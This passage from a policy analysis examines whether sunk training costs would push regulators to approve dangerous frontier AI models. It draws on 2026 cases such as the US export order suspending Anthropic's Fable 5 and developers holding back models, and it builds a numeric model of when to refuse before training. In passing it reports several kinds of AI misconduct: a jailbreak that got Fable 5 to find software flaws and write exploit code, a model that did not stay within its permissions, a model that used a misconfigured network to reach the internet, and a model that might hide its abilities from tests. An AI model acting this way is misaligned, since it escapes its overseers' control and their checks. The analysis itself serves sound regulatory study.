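| Share spent on final runs of released models | 9.6% | 22.6% | 12.3% |

OpenAI's share is about $500 million for all of a year's models combined, so each model cost less than that. The figure is uncertain because Epoch AI had to rely on press reports of OpenAI's spending projections.

No comparable figure is available for the leading closed models of 2026, which their developers do not release. The best substitute comes from the prospectus that Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, published in October before selling shares to the public. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) reports that the company spent $8.95 billion on computing in the first half of the year, and estimates that at least $5.93 billion of it went to training, research and internal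 use. Anthropic treats its computing power as one shared pool and does not disclose how it decides the split.

If final runs took 10–23% of that $5.93 billion, as at the other three companies, Anthropic spent between $0.6 billion and $1.3 billion on all its final runs in six months. This is only a rough guess, because the proportions are a year or two old and the total includes the computing power Anthropic's staff use when they work with Claude.

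A refusal could waste the whole cost of a final training run, but not necessarily. Developers can build several products on one base model. If the fault came from a late stage of training, the company could keep the base and repeat only that stage. It might also keep using the model internally if the refusal covered only release.

### Experiments and failed runs

At all three companies, at least three-quarters of the research computing went to work other than final training runs, including testing ideas at small scale, generating artificial training data and training models they never released. Epoch AI also excludes "derisking runs", the trials that prepare for a final run, from its estimate of final training costs.

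The company can't recover this money, but refusing approval would not waste most of it, because the company would still know which methods worked. Denain and Wu point out that a competitor who learned those methods could reproduce the results for a fraction of the original cost. The company itself should be able to train a replacement at least as cheaply. The main exception is when the regulator objects to the method itself, for instance because every model trained that way turns out to be dangerous.

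Large figures for the cost of "a model" often include research spending. Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho (2026), in *Can AI companies become profitable?*, estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development in the four months before it launched GPT-5 in August 2025. They note that there is no clean way to assign such spending to one model, because the total depends on whether failed experiments and earlier models are counted. They also expect the work on GPT-5 to have helped with its successors. A regulator told that a model cost $5 billion would need to know how much of that the company would have to spend again.

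### Staff and data

Sevilla and colleagues estimate that OpenAI spent about $1.2 billion, mostly in shares, on staff to run its products during GPT-5's four months as its main model. They assumed that 40% of staff costs went on running products and the rest on research, which implies about $1.8 billion for research staff. The split is a weak estimate because they based it on how OpenAI divided its computing power. If regulators refuse to approve a model, its researchers can move to the next one, although some may leave if the company cannot release their work.

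The computing figures already include part of the cost of data, since developers generate some of their data with other models. These estimates do not separate out what companies pay for licences or for examples written by people. A developer that is refused approval can generally reuse its data, unless the data caused the refusal.

### Chips and data centres

The chips used to train an AI model are a redeployable asset, meaning they keep most of their value in another use. If regulators refuse to approve the model, the same chips can start training or running another one almost immediately. A nuclear plant, by contrast, can do little except generate electricity on one site, though Zimmer's owners reused part of theirs for coal power.

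Many developers don't own the chips they use. OpenAI owned very few in 2024, MiniMax rents all its computing power for research, and Anthropic rents Nvidia chips from a competitor, Elon Musk's SpaceXAI. Demand is also strong. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's customers wanted more than it could supply, and it bought $5 billion worth of extra computing power at short notice, at much higher prices than in its long-term contracts, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* (2026). If a regulator refused one model, the freed chips would therefore not stay idle for long.

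Some chips are harder to reuse than others. In a $63 billion deal reported by Fortune and summarised in UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments*, banks and the investment firm Blackstone finance equipment that Anthropic will lease. The chipmaker Broadcom agreed to cover any shortfall between the resale price and 72.5% of the outstanding debt if Anthropic stopped paying. An analyst at the ratings agency KBRA said Google's specialised chips, which Broadcom produces, are harder to lease to someone else than Nvidia's because fewer companies can use them.

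The resale value also depends on what other companies may legally do with the chips. The chips keep their value if a government refuses to approve one model, but if it stopped all new models at once, many owners would want to sell and few companies would want to buy.

### Contracts for computing power

Reuters reported in September 2026 that Anthropic expected to spend at least $518 billion over a decade with six partners, and that about 80% of it could not be cancelled or had to be paid regardless of use (CNA, *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout*). By November the total had reached $895.4 billion, with $70 billion due within 12 months (Boston 25 News, *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing*).

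Anthropic may not have signed $377 billion of new contracts in five weeks. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) warned that the September figure and a later estimate of $807 billion were calculated on different bases, and the same caution applies to the November total. The November total leaves out another $125–150 billion that Anthropic plans to spend on Google's chips, because those deals have no fixed dollar amount. The 80% figure applies to the $518 billion and may not apply to the larger sum.

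Tom's Hardware listed the terms in the October prospectus. These are the five largest contracts with a stated amount:

| Supplier | Amount | Can Anthropic cancel? |
|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | About $161 billion | Only after a default |
| SpaceXAI | Up to $120.5 billion | Yes, with 90 days' notice once initial periods end in early 2027 |
| Google | At least $114.5 billion | Only if Google seriously breaks the contract |
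| Amazon | At least $110 billion | Only if Amazon seriously breaks the contract |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | Only if Microsoft seriously breaks the contract or fails to deliver |

Excluding SpaceXAI's, these contracts total about $430 billion. Anthropic has not yet paid most of this money, so it is not a sunk cost in the ordinary sense. But if Anthropic must pay regardless of what a regulator decides, a forward-looking comparison excludes the payment, just as it excludes money already spent. Computing power for the next model then looks almost free, while a refusal that left the chips idle would waste capacity the company must pay for anyway.

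Anthropic usually books most of its computing capacity 12 to 18 months ahead. A government that required approval before a training run would therefore often decide after the company had committed to the chips.

### One refused model against its developer's income

By the end of October, Anthropic's revenue was running at $81 billion a year, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026). If, unrealistically, the whole $5.93 billion from the first half of 2026 went on a single model and a refusal wasted all of it, the loss would equal a little less than four weeks of revenue at that rate.

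Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, but it held about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September. The $5 billion spent on Shoreham nearly bankrupted its owner. A refusal that cost Anthropic as much would be painful but would not threaten its survival.

For OpenAI in 2025, the same loss would have been much more serious. It spent $5 billion in the four months before GPT-5, close to the $6 billion it earned in revenue over the next four. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026) cites an unnamed source who put OpenAI's revenue at $50 billion a year in October 2026. A small developer with one important model and little cash could still be in the position of Shoreham's owner.

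### Why a delay can cost nearly as much

Byron's owner waited 13 months for a full-power licence and then had a plant that could earn money for decades. GPT-5 was OpenAI's main model for about four months, so a 13-month delay would have lasted about three times as long as that period.

Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into an index of AI capability. GPT-4 led the index for roughly a year after its release in March 2023, and no later model has led for much more than three months. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the leader has changed 17 times since February 2024, and the median lead lasted about seven weeks. A model held back for two months might therefore never lead.

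These figures overstate the cost of delay in some ways. A model can earn money without being the best, and a company loses little if its own newer model takes the lead. Sevilla and colleagues estimated that OpenAI made about $2 billion during GPT-5's four-month run, after paying for the computing power to serve customers. A two-month delay to the launch would have halved that run if the next model had still arrived on time. But OpenAI would have kept selling its older models, and the $2 billion already includes some of those sales. A delay that applied equally to every developer would also cost each of them less, because no rival would get ahead.

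Companies will probably still fight a delay almost as hard as a refusal, because a regulator that asked for four months of extra tests might end an AI model's commercial life. The FDA can send a drug back for more work without doing that.

A trained model's rapid loss of value also helps a regulator that keeps refusing approval. The developer soon has a successor and then has less reason to keep fighting for the old model, whereas an idle reactor remains a visible waste for years.

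### Cheap to run once trained

In the first half of 2026, Anthropic took in $16.29 billion from customers and spent $2.38 billion serving them. That left about 85 cents of each dollar of revenue, or 66 cents after also subtracting partners' fees and marketing. OpenAI's margin on GPT-5 was lower, at about 30% after computing costs. The high margin a finished model can still earn therefore counts heavily in favour of approving it, as future earnings did for the plant in the worked example.

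However, a refusal destroys less value when the developer can still offer its existing models. Demand from Anthropic's customers already exceeds its computing power, so it could use the chips meant for the refused model to run an older one. Customers would lose the difference in quality between the two models, which may be small for writing emails and large for difficult programming. The loss would be much greater if the new model could do something valuable that no older model could.

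### One model, a class of models, or a general halt

A regulator should face only moderate sunk-cost pressure when it refuses a single model from a large developer. Most of the developer's research, staff and equipment would remain useful, and it could probably afford to lose the final training run. It would still lobby hard to avoid losing sales, but it would do that even if training had cost nothing.

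Regulators would find it much harder to sustain a refusal that covered a whole class of models, such as all those above some level of capability. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) calculates that Anthropic needs annual revenue in the hundreds of billions of dollars to recoup its computing commitments. It could keep selling permitted models, but probably not enough to reach that revenue. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi reads the prospectus as a plan built on AI systems that help to develop better ones, and notes the company's claim that it will lose to its rivals without them. If that reading is right, a ban on that class of model would threaten the whole business. A narrower ban would be easier to enforce if developers could comply by removing one dangerous ability and selling the model without it.

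Pressure would be strongest against a general halt. An opinion article in Common Dreams argues that Anthropic's fixed commitments create "a powerful incentive against any pause", and that ordinary investors will join the opposition once pension funds hold the shares. The payments are the same with or without a pause, so the incentive comes from the risk that a pause would leave the company without enough revenue to make them. It could not survive that for long, and its failure would hurt lenders and suppliers as well as shareholders. Broadcom's guarantee alone could cost it about $43 billion.

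If a general halt stopped only new training, Anthropic could run its existing models on the chips it no longer needed for research. But serving customers took at most 27% of its computing budget in the first half of 2026, so it would have to sell nearly four times as much service to fill the same capacity. Customers were waiting for more service, but probably not that much more at the same prices. If the halt also covered models already in use, almost all the equipment would sit idle. The Common Dreams article proposes a licensing law that would let the government order a pause that no such contract can override. That would stop a developer from using its contracts as a legal defence, but somebody would still have to pay for the idle chips.

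## Have finished AI models been kept from use?

Developers and the US government kept finished AI models from some or all of their intended users in 2026. In most cases, the developer made the decision. The main exception came in June, when the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw its two newest models three days after their release. The order lasted 18 days, and nobody proposed making it permanent.

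### The order of 12 June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They shared one underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against misuse by hackers. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few trusted partners for defending computer systems.

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. From then on it needed an export licence to provide either model to anyone abroad or to any foreign national in the United States. The requirement covered its own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, The Straits Times reported in *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top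 AI models*. The law firm Spencer Fane wrote in *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) that the company had roughly 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality that quickly, so it switched both models off for all customers.

Americans lost access to the models because the deadline was short and Anthropic had no check on users' nationality, although the order did not forbid Americans to use them. With a few weeks' notice, Anthropic might have kept serving Americans. The government had no licensing procedure for AI models like the one for reactors, so it used export law. The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls this the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model, meaning one of the most capable available.

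### A disputed fault

The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets round a model's safeguards. They had used it to make Fable 5 find weaknesses in software, and in one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit one. Amazon had invested $13 billion in Anthropic, according to Jacobs in *Anthropic's Fable 5 shutdown ends with tougher safeguards and federal approval*, so a large stake in a developer evidently does not always stop an investor from reporting a fault.

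Lutnick justified his order by saying that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain the models, Reuters reported in The Straits Times' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). He did not explain how those services would use the models. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that one of the rules he cited concerns military-intelligence users from a short list of countries, but his order covered foreigners of every nationality.

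Anthropic thought the fault was minor. It reported that several weaker models, including one from OpenAI and one from a Chinese developer, could find the same software weaknesses, and that every model it tried could reproduce the one piece of attack code. Anthropic was testing its own product, but it named the models, which makes the claim easier for others to check.

A senior official gave Fox Business a different account, blaming the order on Anthropic's reaction to the government's concerns (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). If that is right, the order was partly a response to how Anthropic behaved, and a more cooperative developer might have kept a model with the same fault on sale.

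Earlier in the year, Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put the company on a national security blacklist. Officials may have found it easier to shut down a product because they already distrusted its maker. Similarly, the officials who halted Revolution Wind served a president who opposed offshore wind. The order is therefore weak evidence of how firm a regulator would be with a developer on good terms with the government.

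A person close to Anthropic also told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 before its release and approved it. If so, the government reversed its approval within three days, which Justice Douglas would not have expected of an agency with a record to protect. But an informal approval probably commits officials much less than a permit they have defended through years of hearings.

### How the suspension ended

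Pressure to lift the order began almost at once. By Sunday 14 June, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including some from Nvidia and Adobe, had signed an open letter asking for it to be lifted, according to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. Four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, sent Lutnick 12 questions on 18 June in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked what evidence he had, whether unrestricted models had the same abilities, and whether he had asked the company to fix the problem before acting.

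The order's legal basis was also doubtful. People who use Fable 5 over the internet receive its answers but never the model itself. According to the Harvard essay, it is doubtful that this counts as an export, because the Commerce Department has treated cloud computing as a service outside its export rules. The government could reply that foreigners can copy a model's abilities by asking it a huge number of questions and training their own model on the answers. The essay argues that this reply is weak, because the rules for exports to foreigners inside the United States already exempt finished software, even though a skilled person can work out its source code with a lot of effort.

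A company called Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on 23 June. Anthropic negotiated instead, and its technical staff met officials almost every day. The government lifted the order a week after the lawsuit began. Anthropic has since circulated a draft bill that would let only a federal judge suspend a model, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*

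Meanwhile Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that watches the conversation and blocks dangerous requests. Anthropic says the classifier stopped Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, but also blocked harmless programming requests more often. When it blocked a request, an older model, Opus 4.8, answered instead. The Commerce Department's testing centre examined the old and new safeguards, and Anthropic reports that the centre's researchers considered both extraordinarily strong. If they thought that of the old safeguards, the new classifier is unlikely to have been the only reason for lifting the order.

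Lutnick eased the restrictions in two steps. On 26 June he allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations but reserved the right to change the list at any time, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On 30 June he dropped the licence requirement for both models. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* that Anthropic agreed in return to look for security risks, help develop standards for future models and report malicious activity to the government. Fable 5 went back on sale worldwide on 1 July. Mythos 5 still went only to approved American organisations, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban*.

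In the terms used for Fermi 1, Fable 5 was delayed until it was repaired, and Mythos 5 came back with limits. The repair was far easier than the one at Byron because Anthropic added a filter and left its main model alone. Faults in a model's safeguards may often be this easy to repair, which makes delays short and gives a regulator little reason to refuse approval permanently. A fault in the model's own tendencies could take much longer to repair.

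### Did anyone argue from the money already spent?

Zwentendorf's supporters had openly appealed to the money already spent on the plant. Neither Anthropic, in its public statements on the suspension, nor the four members of Congress made that argument. The company objected to "recalling a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people" and warned that the same standard would stop nearly every new model in the industry. The members of Congress wrote about precedent, American competitiveness and the businesses that relied on advanced AI. Other critics argued that the shutdown gave Chinese developers time to catch up, according to NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026).

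These are all claims about future losses, which a forward-looking comparison should count. But some of the losses are possible only because the model was built and released. Before training, Fable 5 had no users who could lose access to it. Even after release, three days is a short time for businesses to come to depend on a product.

The negotiations were private, so the cost of training may have come up in them. Both sides also had little reason to mention it, because they were discussing how to bring the models back, and the money spent on training is wasted only if a refusal lasts.

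### What 18 days cost

Anthropic does not seem to have published the cost of the suspension, but later figures allow a rough upper estimate. More than two months after its release, Fable 5 accounted for about 11% of business spending on Anthropic's tools, according to payments data from 70,000 companies, reported by the Financial Times and relayed in International Business Times' *Anthropic's Priciest AI Model Struggles for Adoption as Cheaper Rivals Gain Ground*. Anthropic's revenue was running at $47 billion a year in May and $65 billion in July. If Fable 5 would have earned 11% of that revenue from the start, the 18-day suspension cost Anthropic between $250 million and $350 million in sales.

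The actual loss was probably well below that, because many customers could switch to Opus 4.8, which stayed available. The order also did not affect the models behind Claude Code, a programming tool that Exame's *Crise com governo dos EUA já mexeu no valuation pré-IPO da Anthropic* (2026) describes as the company's main revenue driver.

Exame also reported that a contract tracking the expected price of Anthropic's shares fell from about $1,800 to $1,627 the day after the order, a drop of nearly 10%. Only about $8.6 million was at stake in that market, so the price is weak evidence of what large investors thought. The forecasting firm FutureSearch expected the models back around 22 July. Its pessimistic view was that the suspension could last until January 2027, much longer than it actually did.

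This was an easy case for the government because a substitute was on sale and revenue was still growing. We can't infer from it what officials would do with a model that earned most of its developer's income.

### GPT-5.6: a request instead of an order

The government was milder with OpenAI. In late June, OpenAI delayed the full public launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request and gave the model only to a small group of vetted partners, according to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. OpenAI warned that such oversight should not become the long-term default. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that he did not mind extensive safety testing but disliked "the government picking the customers".

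This was formally voluntary, but the same government had shut down a rival's best models two weeks earlier, so OpenAI had good reason to expect an order if it refused. Acting before the launch was also easier on customers, because they weren't using the product yet.

### Models that developers held back themselves

Four more cases from 2026 involved no public order from a government:

| Model | Developer's decision | Reason | What stayed on sale |
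|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI shelved the release planned for October | In internal tests the model did not reliably stay within what it had permission to do | GPT-6 Astra |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI limited the strongest cyber functions to selected testers from launch in September | Risk of serious cyberattacks | The rest of the model |
| A Muse model | Meta delayed the launch | Safety and security concerns | Earlier Muse models |
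| Gemini 3.5 Pro | Google shelved it | Unclear | Google's smaller Flash models |

GPT-6.1 Astra is the most useful of these cases because OpenAI gave up a finished product shortly before its planned release, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Reuters relayed in September. OpenAI reportedly kept the base model for further training, so it may have lost only the later stages of training and some months of sales. It had also begun selling a new flagship, GPT-6 Astra, that month, so it had less to lose by holding back the next model.

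The limits on GPT-6 Astra cost OpenAI even less. OpenAI had rated the model "critical", the top level of its own scale for cyber risk, but it could remove the dangerous functions from the public version and sell the rest. In the spring, Anthropic had similarly kept an earlier Mythos model from wide release because of its hacking abilities, then built a public version with safeguards. Nuclear regulators rarely have such a choice, because a reactor running at half power still has most of its hazards.

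We know of Meta's delay only from its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. He mentioned it in September while suggesting that the industry did not need a general slowdown, so he had a motive to present the delay as proof that companies restrain themselves. Google's decision may have had nothing to do with safety. Google announced Gemini 4 Argon at the end of September, and a company has little reason to launch a model that it is about to replace.

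These decisions show that the cost of training does not force a developer to release what it has trained. They are weak evidence of what a regulator could do, because a developer can choose to hold a model back when doing so does it the least harm. The developer also gets part of the benefit, since it avoids the scandal, lawsuits and investigations that a dangerous release might bring. A regulator that refuses approval against the developer's will has to act when the danger appears, and the developer will fight the decision.

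### The European Commission's new power

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has had the legal power to enforce the EU's AI Act against makers of general-purpose models. It can require a company to restrict a model's availability on the European market, or to withdraw or recall the model. A company that disobeys can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

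It is unclear whether the Commission has used this power on any model. If it has not, that would show little, because three months is a short time to evaluate a model, hear the company and reach a decision. The Act also lets the Commission talk to the company first and make the company's promises binding. Like the rule that the appeal board applied at Byron, this procedure will tend to lead to repairs or limits.

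In some ways the Commission is well placed to refuse. It does not approve models before release, so it has no earlier decision of its own to defend. The developer could also still sell the model outside Europe, so a refusal would destroy much less of the model's value. But because the model could still be sold elsewhere, a refusal would do little against a danger that crosses borders, such as a cyberattack launched from another continent.

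### Use inside the company

A company may still use a model internally when customers cannot buy it. Lutnick's order barred Anthropic's foreign employees from both models, until he exempted them for Mythos 5 on 26 June, but it did not stop the company's American staff from using the models to write software or help develop the next one. OpenAI likewise remained free to build on the same base after it decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra.

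Keeping a model inside the company removes most of the risk that criminals will misuse it, provided nobody steals it. But OpenAI's reported worry about GPT-6.1 Astra was that the model exceeded its permissions, and a model can do that on the developer's own computers. A government that refused release but allowed internal use would find the refusal easier to sustain, because the developer would lose less, but the risk of the model exceeding its permissions would largely remain.

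## Would approval before training remove the pressure?

If a government refused permission before training, the developer would still have most of its money and would have no finished model to use internally. Whether that makes refusal easier depends on how much of the pressure on regulators comes from the cost of training. For a large AI developer, much of the pressure comes from expected sales, which are at stake whether approval comes before or after training.

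### The Sanders–Casar bill

The main American proposal to require approval before training is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced on 23 September 2026. It would permanently ban AI systems that exceed human abilities in most fields or could destroy or disempower humanity. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that it would also pause work on any system trained with 10²⁵ or more operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had staff and rules in place. After that, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell such systems.

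That threshold is low. A run of that size would cost roughly $12 million to $56 million on Denain and Wu's assumptions. The department would usually rule before a big developer had spent much on the run itself.

Accounts differ on what the bill would require before development. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), companies would submit plans before development and get final approval before public deployment. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* describes government authorization to develop a model as well as approval to deploy it. Submitting a plan is a much weaker requirement than getting it approved. If officials only received the plan, they would still make the real decision after training, and they would have to explain why they hadn't objected earlier.

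The department could also order a company to disconnect, modify or disable a dangerous finished system, according to Tom's Guide. The sponsors' press release, which the Orlando Advocate reprinted as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, says the department would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. Destroying a working system is about the hardest refusal a regulator can make, so the bill would still need officials who could resist sunk-cost pressure.

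The bill's sponsors narrowed their definition of superintelligence in September. An earlier summary, Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. Some models already on sale arguably do that, and banning them would have meant withdrawing products with many users. The later wording covers only systems that exceed people in most domains, so more of the ban's effect would come before such systems are built.

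Landes's *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* reports that both versions of the bill, H.R. 10538 and S. 5493, were still in committee after the November elections. The Associated Press had given the bill long odds in a Republican Congress (*Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, Los Angeles Times, 2026). Landes reports that Democrats have since won both chambers, and the sponsors had wanted the bill to be a top priority if that happened (*Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*, Common Dreams). But unpassed bills lapse when a Congress ends in January, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce it. President Trump, who told the United Nations in September that he would encourage superintelligence, could also veto it.

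### Proposals that wait for a model

Most competing proposals would apply at a later stage. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill by California Republican Jay Obernolte, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting any later reinforcement learning. A large developer would have to publish a framework explaining how it tests for catastrophic risk and decides whether to deploy a model or use it internally.

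For the biggest developers, the Commerce Department would license independent organisations to assess whether the safeguards were adequate, meaning that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This is a balancing test, so once a model was finished, its training cost would not count, just as construction costs did not count at Sellafield.

The bill does give these organisations a reason to report faults rather than overlook them. An organisation can lose its licence if a model it has verified turns out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it shows that it had reported the problem and recommended a sufficient remedy, which the developer then failed to carry out.

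Anthropic's draft bill sets a much higher bar for blocking a model. CNA reported in October that the bill would let the government block a model's release or use only if there was a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington, and no other agency could suspend development, deployment or internal use.

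An untrained model would be very hard to prove an imminent risk, so this test would nearly always delay the decision until after training. It also puts the burden of proof on the government, so unclear evidence would favour the developer, unlike at the FDA or at Byron. But a judge would have no earlier approval to defend, and the requirement for evidence would protect companies from an official with a grudge. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes the text as an early, private draft, so the test may change.

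Two other bills would also have the government intervene late. Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) describes one that would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to shut down or slow dangerous models, and require them to build the technical means to do so. The U.S. Senate bill S. 2938 would bar developers from deploying models if they had not complied with a federal testing programme, with a fine of at least $1 million a day. The minimum fine would be less than 0.5% of Anthropic's revenue, which was about $220 million a day by late October.

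| Proposal | When the decision comes | Who makes it |
|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Before development and again before deployment | A new federal department |
| FRONTIER Act | Before deployment or internal use | The developer, with outside assessment |
| Anthropic's draft | Once there is an imminent risk | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request |
| AI Kill Switch Act | When the government finds a model too dangerous | The Department of Homeland Security |

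### Other reasons for deciding early

Many people argue for a decision before training without relying on sunk-cost pressure. David Janků gives several other reasons in the Centre for Future Generations' *Why we should regulate AI before development*. Some dangerous abilities may appear only after release. A sufficiently advanced model might recognise a test and hide what it can do. Thieves could steal a dangerous model that its developer had decided not to release, or the developer could leak it by accident.

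Janků expects that developers would probably withhold a model they knew to be dangerous, or that stronger regulations would stop its release. His argument about theft therefore works even if every refusal after training holds. The sponsors of the Sanders–Casar bill cite the hundreds of billions of dollars that companies are investing as evidence of a race, not as a reason to expect officials to give in. The opinion article that warned about Anthropic's fixed contracts comes closer to a sunk-cost argument, though most of that money has not been paid yet.

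These problems need different remedies. Better security could greatly reduce the risk of theft, and if theft were the only problem, it might make approval before training unnecessary. But it would not stop a regulator from approving a model it had found to be dangerous.

### When is it better to refuse at the start?

How much a weak regulator matters depends on how likely a model is to be dangerous. Suppose that training a model costs 1 and using it yields 3. A dangerous model also causes harm of 10 if it is used. Tests after training catch 90% of dangerous models and raise no false alarms. Let r be the share of caught models that the regulator refuses.

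If 30% of models are dangerous, 100 training runs turn out as follows:

| | Number of models | Value of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe and used | 70 | 3 − 1 = 2 | 140 |
| Dangerous, missed by the tests and used | 3 | 3 − 1 − 10 = −8 | −24 |
| Dangerous, caught and refused | 27r | −1 | −27r |
| Dangerous, caught and approved anyway | 27(1 − r) | −8 | −216 + 216r |

The total is −100 + 189r, or −1 + 1.89r per run. Refusing every run at the start is worth 0, so it is the better choice if r is below about 0.53, that is, if the regulator refuses fewer than about 53 of every 100 dangerous models it catches.

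If only 10% are dangerous, 90 models are safe and the tests catch nine of the ten dangerous ones. The total is 180 − 8 − 72 + 63r = 100 + 63r, or 1 + 0.63r per run, so training is worthwhile even if the regulator never refuses anything.

With these numbers, the regulator's later firmness affects whether to allow training only when between 20% and about 54% of models are dangerous. Below that range, allowing training is better regardless of what the regulator does later. Above it, refusing at the start is better even if the regulator would later refuse every dangerous model it catches, because too few training runs produce a usable model.

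The result also depends heavily on the size of the harm. If a dangerous model did harm of 100 instead of 10, training at a 10% risk would be worthwhile only if the regulator refused at least 92% of the dangerous models it caught. At a 30% risk, training would never be worthwhile, because the few dangerous models the tests missed would do too much damage.

Some supporters of the Sanders–Casar bill think the danger is far greater than that. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind who was speaking for himself, said that existential catastrophe was the "most likely outcome" on the current path, according to the Los Angeles Times. Anyone who agrees with him has enough reason to stop the most advanced training runs without an argument about sunk costs. That argument matters most to people who think the risk is serious but would accept it if they trusted the regulator to refuse dangerous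 models.

### Harm during training

The example assumes that a dangerous model does no harm until it goes into use. Suppose instead that each dangerous model causes an expected harm of 2 during training and testing, for instance because of a one-in-five chance that somebody steals it and does damage worth 10. At a 30% risk, the value of a run falls to −1.6 + 1.89r, and the regulator has to refuse about 85% of caught models to make training worthwhile. If the expected harm is 3, training isn't worthwhile even if the regulator refuses all of them.

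At a 10% risk, an expected harm of 2 makes much less difference. The run is still worth 0.8 + 0.63r, so training remains the better choice for any r.

Harm during training is a real possibility. *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation* (Lorica, 2026) reports that in September a model inside OpenAI exploited a badly configured network to get limited internet access, and that the company paused some training while it strengthened its safeguards. An approval requirement just before release would have come too late to prevent this. But OpenAI has also described several layers of isolation for its training systems, and if they work, the risk of harm during training is a weaker reason to refuse whole runs.

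### Would officials be firmer before training?

Requiring approval before training helps only if officials are more willing to refuse at that stage. In the worked example, the developer stands to make 3 from a finished model and 2 from one it has not yet paid to train. Its incentive to fight a refusal is therefore a third smaller before training, which is a useful reduction but leaves most of the pressure in place. If training cost 0.3 instead of 1, the incentive would be only a tenth smaller.

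Unlike in the power plant example, a regulator that ignores the cost of training should still refuse a caught model, because the model yields 3 and does harm of 10. Past spending would change the result of a forward-looking comparison only for a model with an expected harm between 2 and 3. If officials often approve much more dangerous models, the likely causes are lobbying, doubts about the tests or the sunk-cost bias that psychologists have measured, and some of these would also affect an early decision.

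Waiting until after training does create some new opponents of refusal, such as the businesses that lost Fable 5 in June, and it leaves officials open to accusations of waste.

However, regulators can face the argument from foreign competition whether approval comes before or after training. "Whoever wins superintelligence wins," Trump said in September, according to Roll Call, and Casar acknowledged that some people object to a compulsory American pause without an international agreement. One model treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), tries to meet that objection by holding back development in many countries together. It concedes that the United States would give up its technological lead and that industry and financial markets would bear costs. If only one country required approval before training, its regulators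 would probably face the competition argument again with every large run.

### How little anyone knows beforehand

Before training, a developer can tell the regulator how much computing power it plans to use, what data it has and how it will train the model, but it can't say for certain what the model will be able to do. A regulator that must rule then may refuse many harmless models or approve dangerous ones. The Atomic Energy Commission was in a similar position when it permitted Fermi 1 before the research was complete.

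In the worked example, suppose the regulator refuses 40% of the models it catches and doesn't know whether the risk in a proposed run is 10% or 30%. Wrongly stopping a 10% run loses about 1.25, while wrongly allowing a 30% run loses about 0.24, so the regulator should allow the run unless it is at least 84% sure the risk is 30%. If the harm were 100, it should stop the run at either level of risk, so not knowing which was right wouldn't matter.

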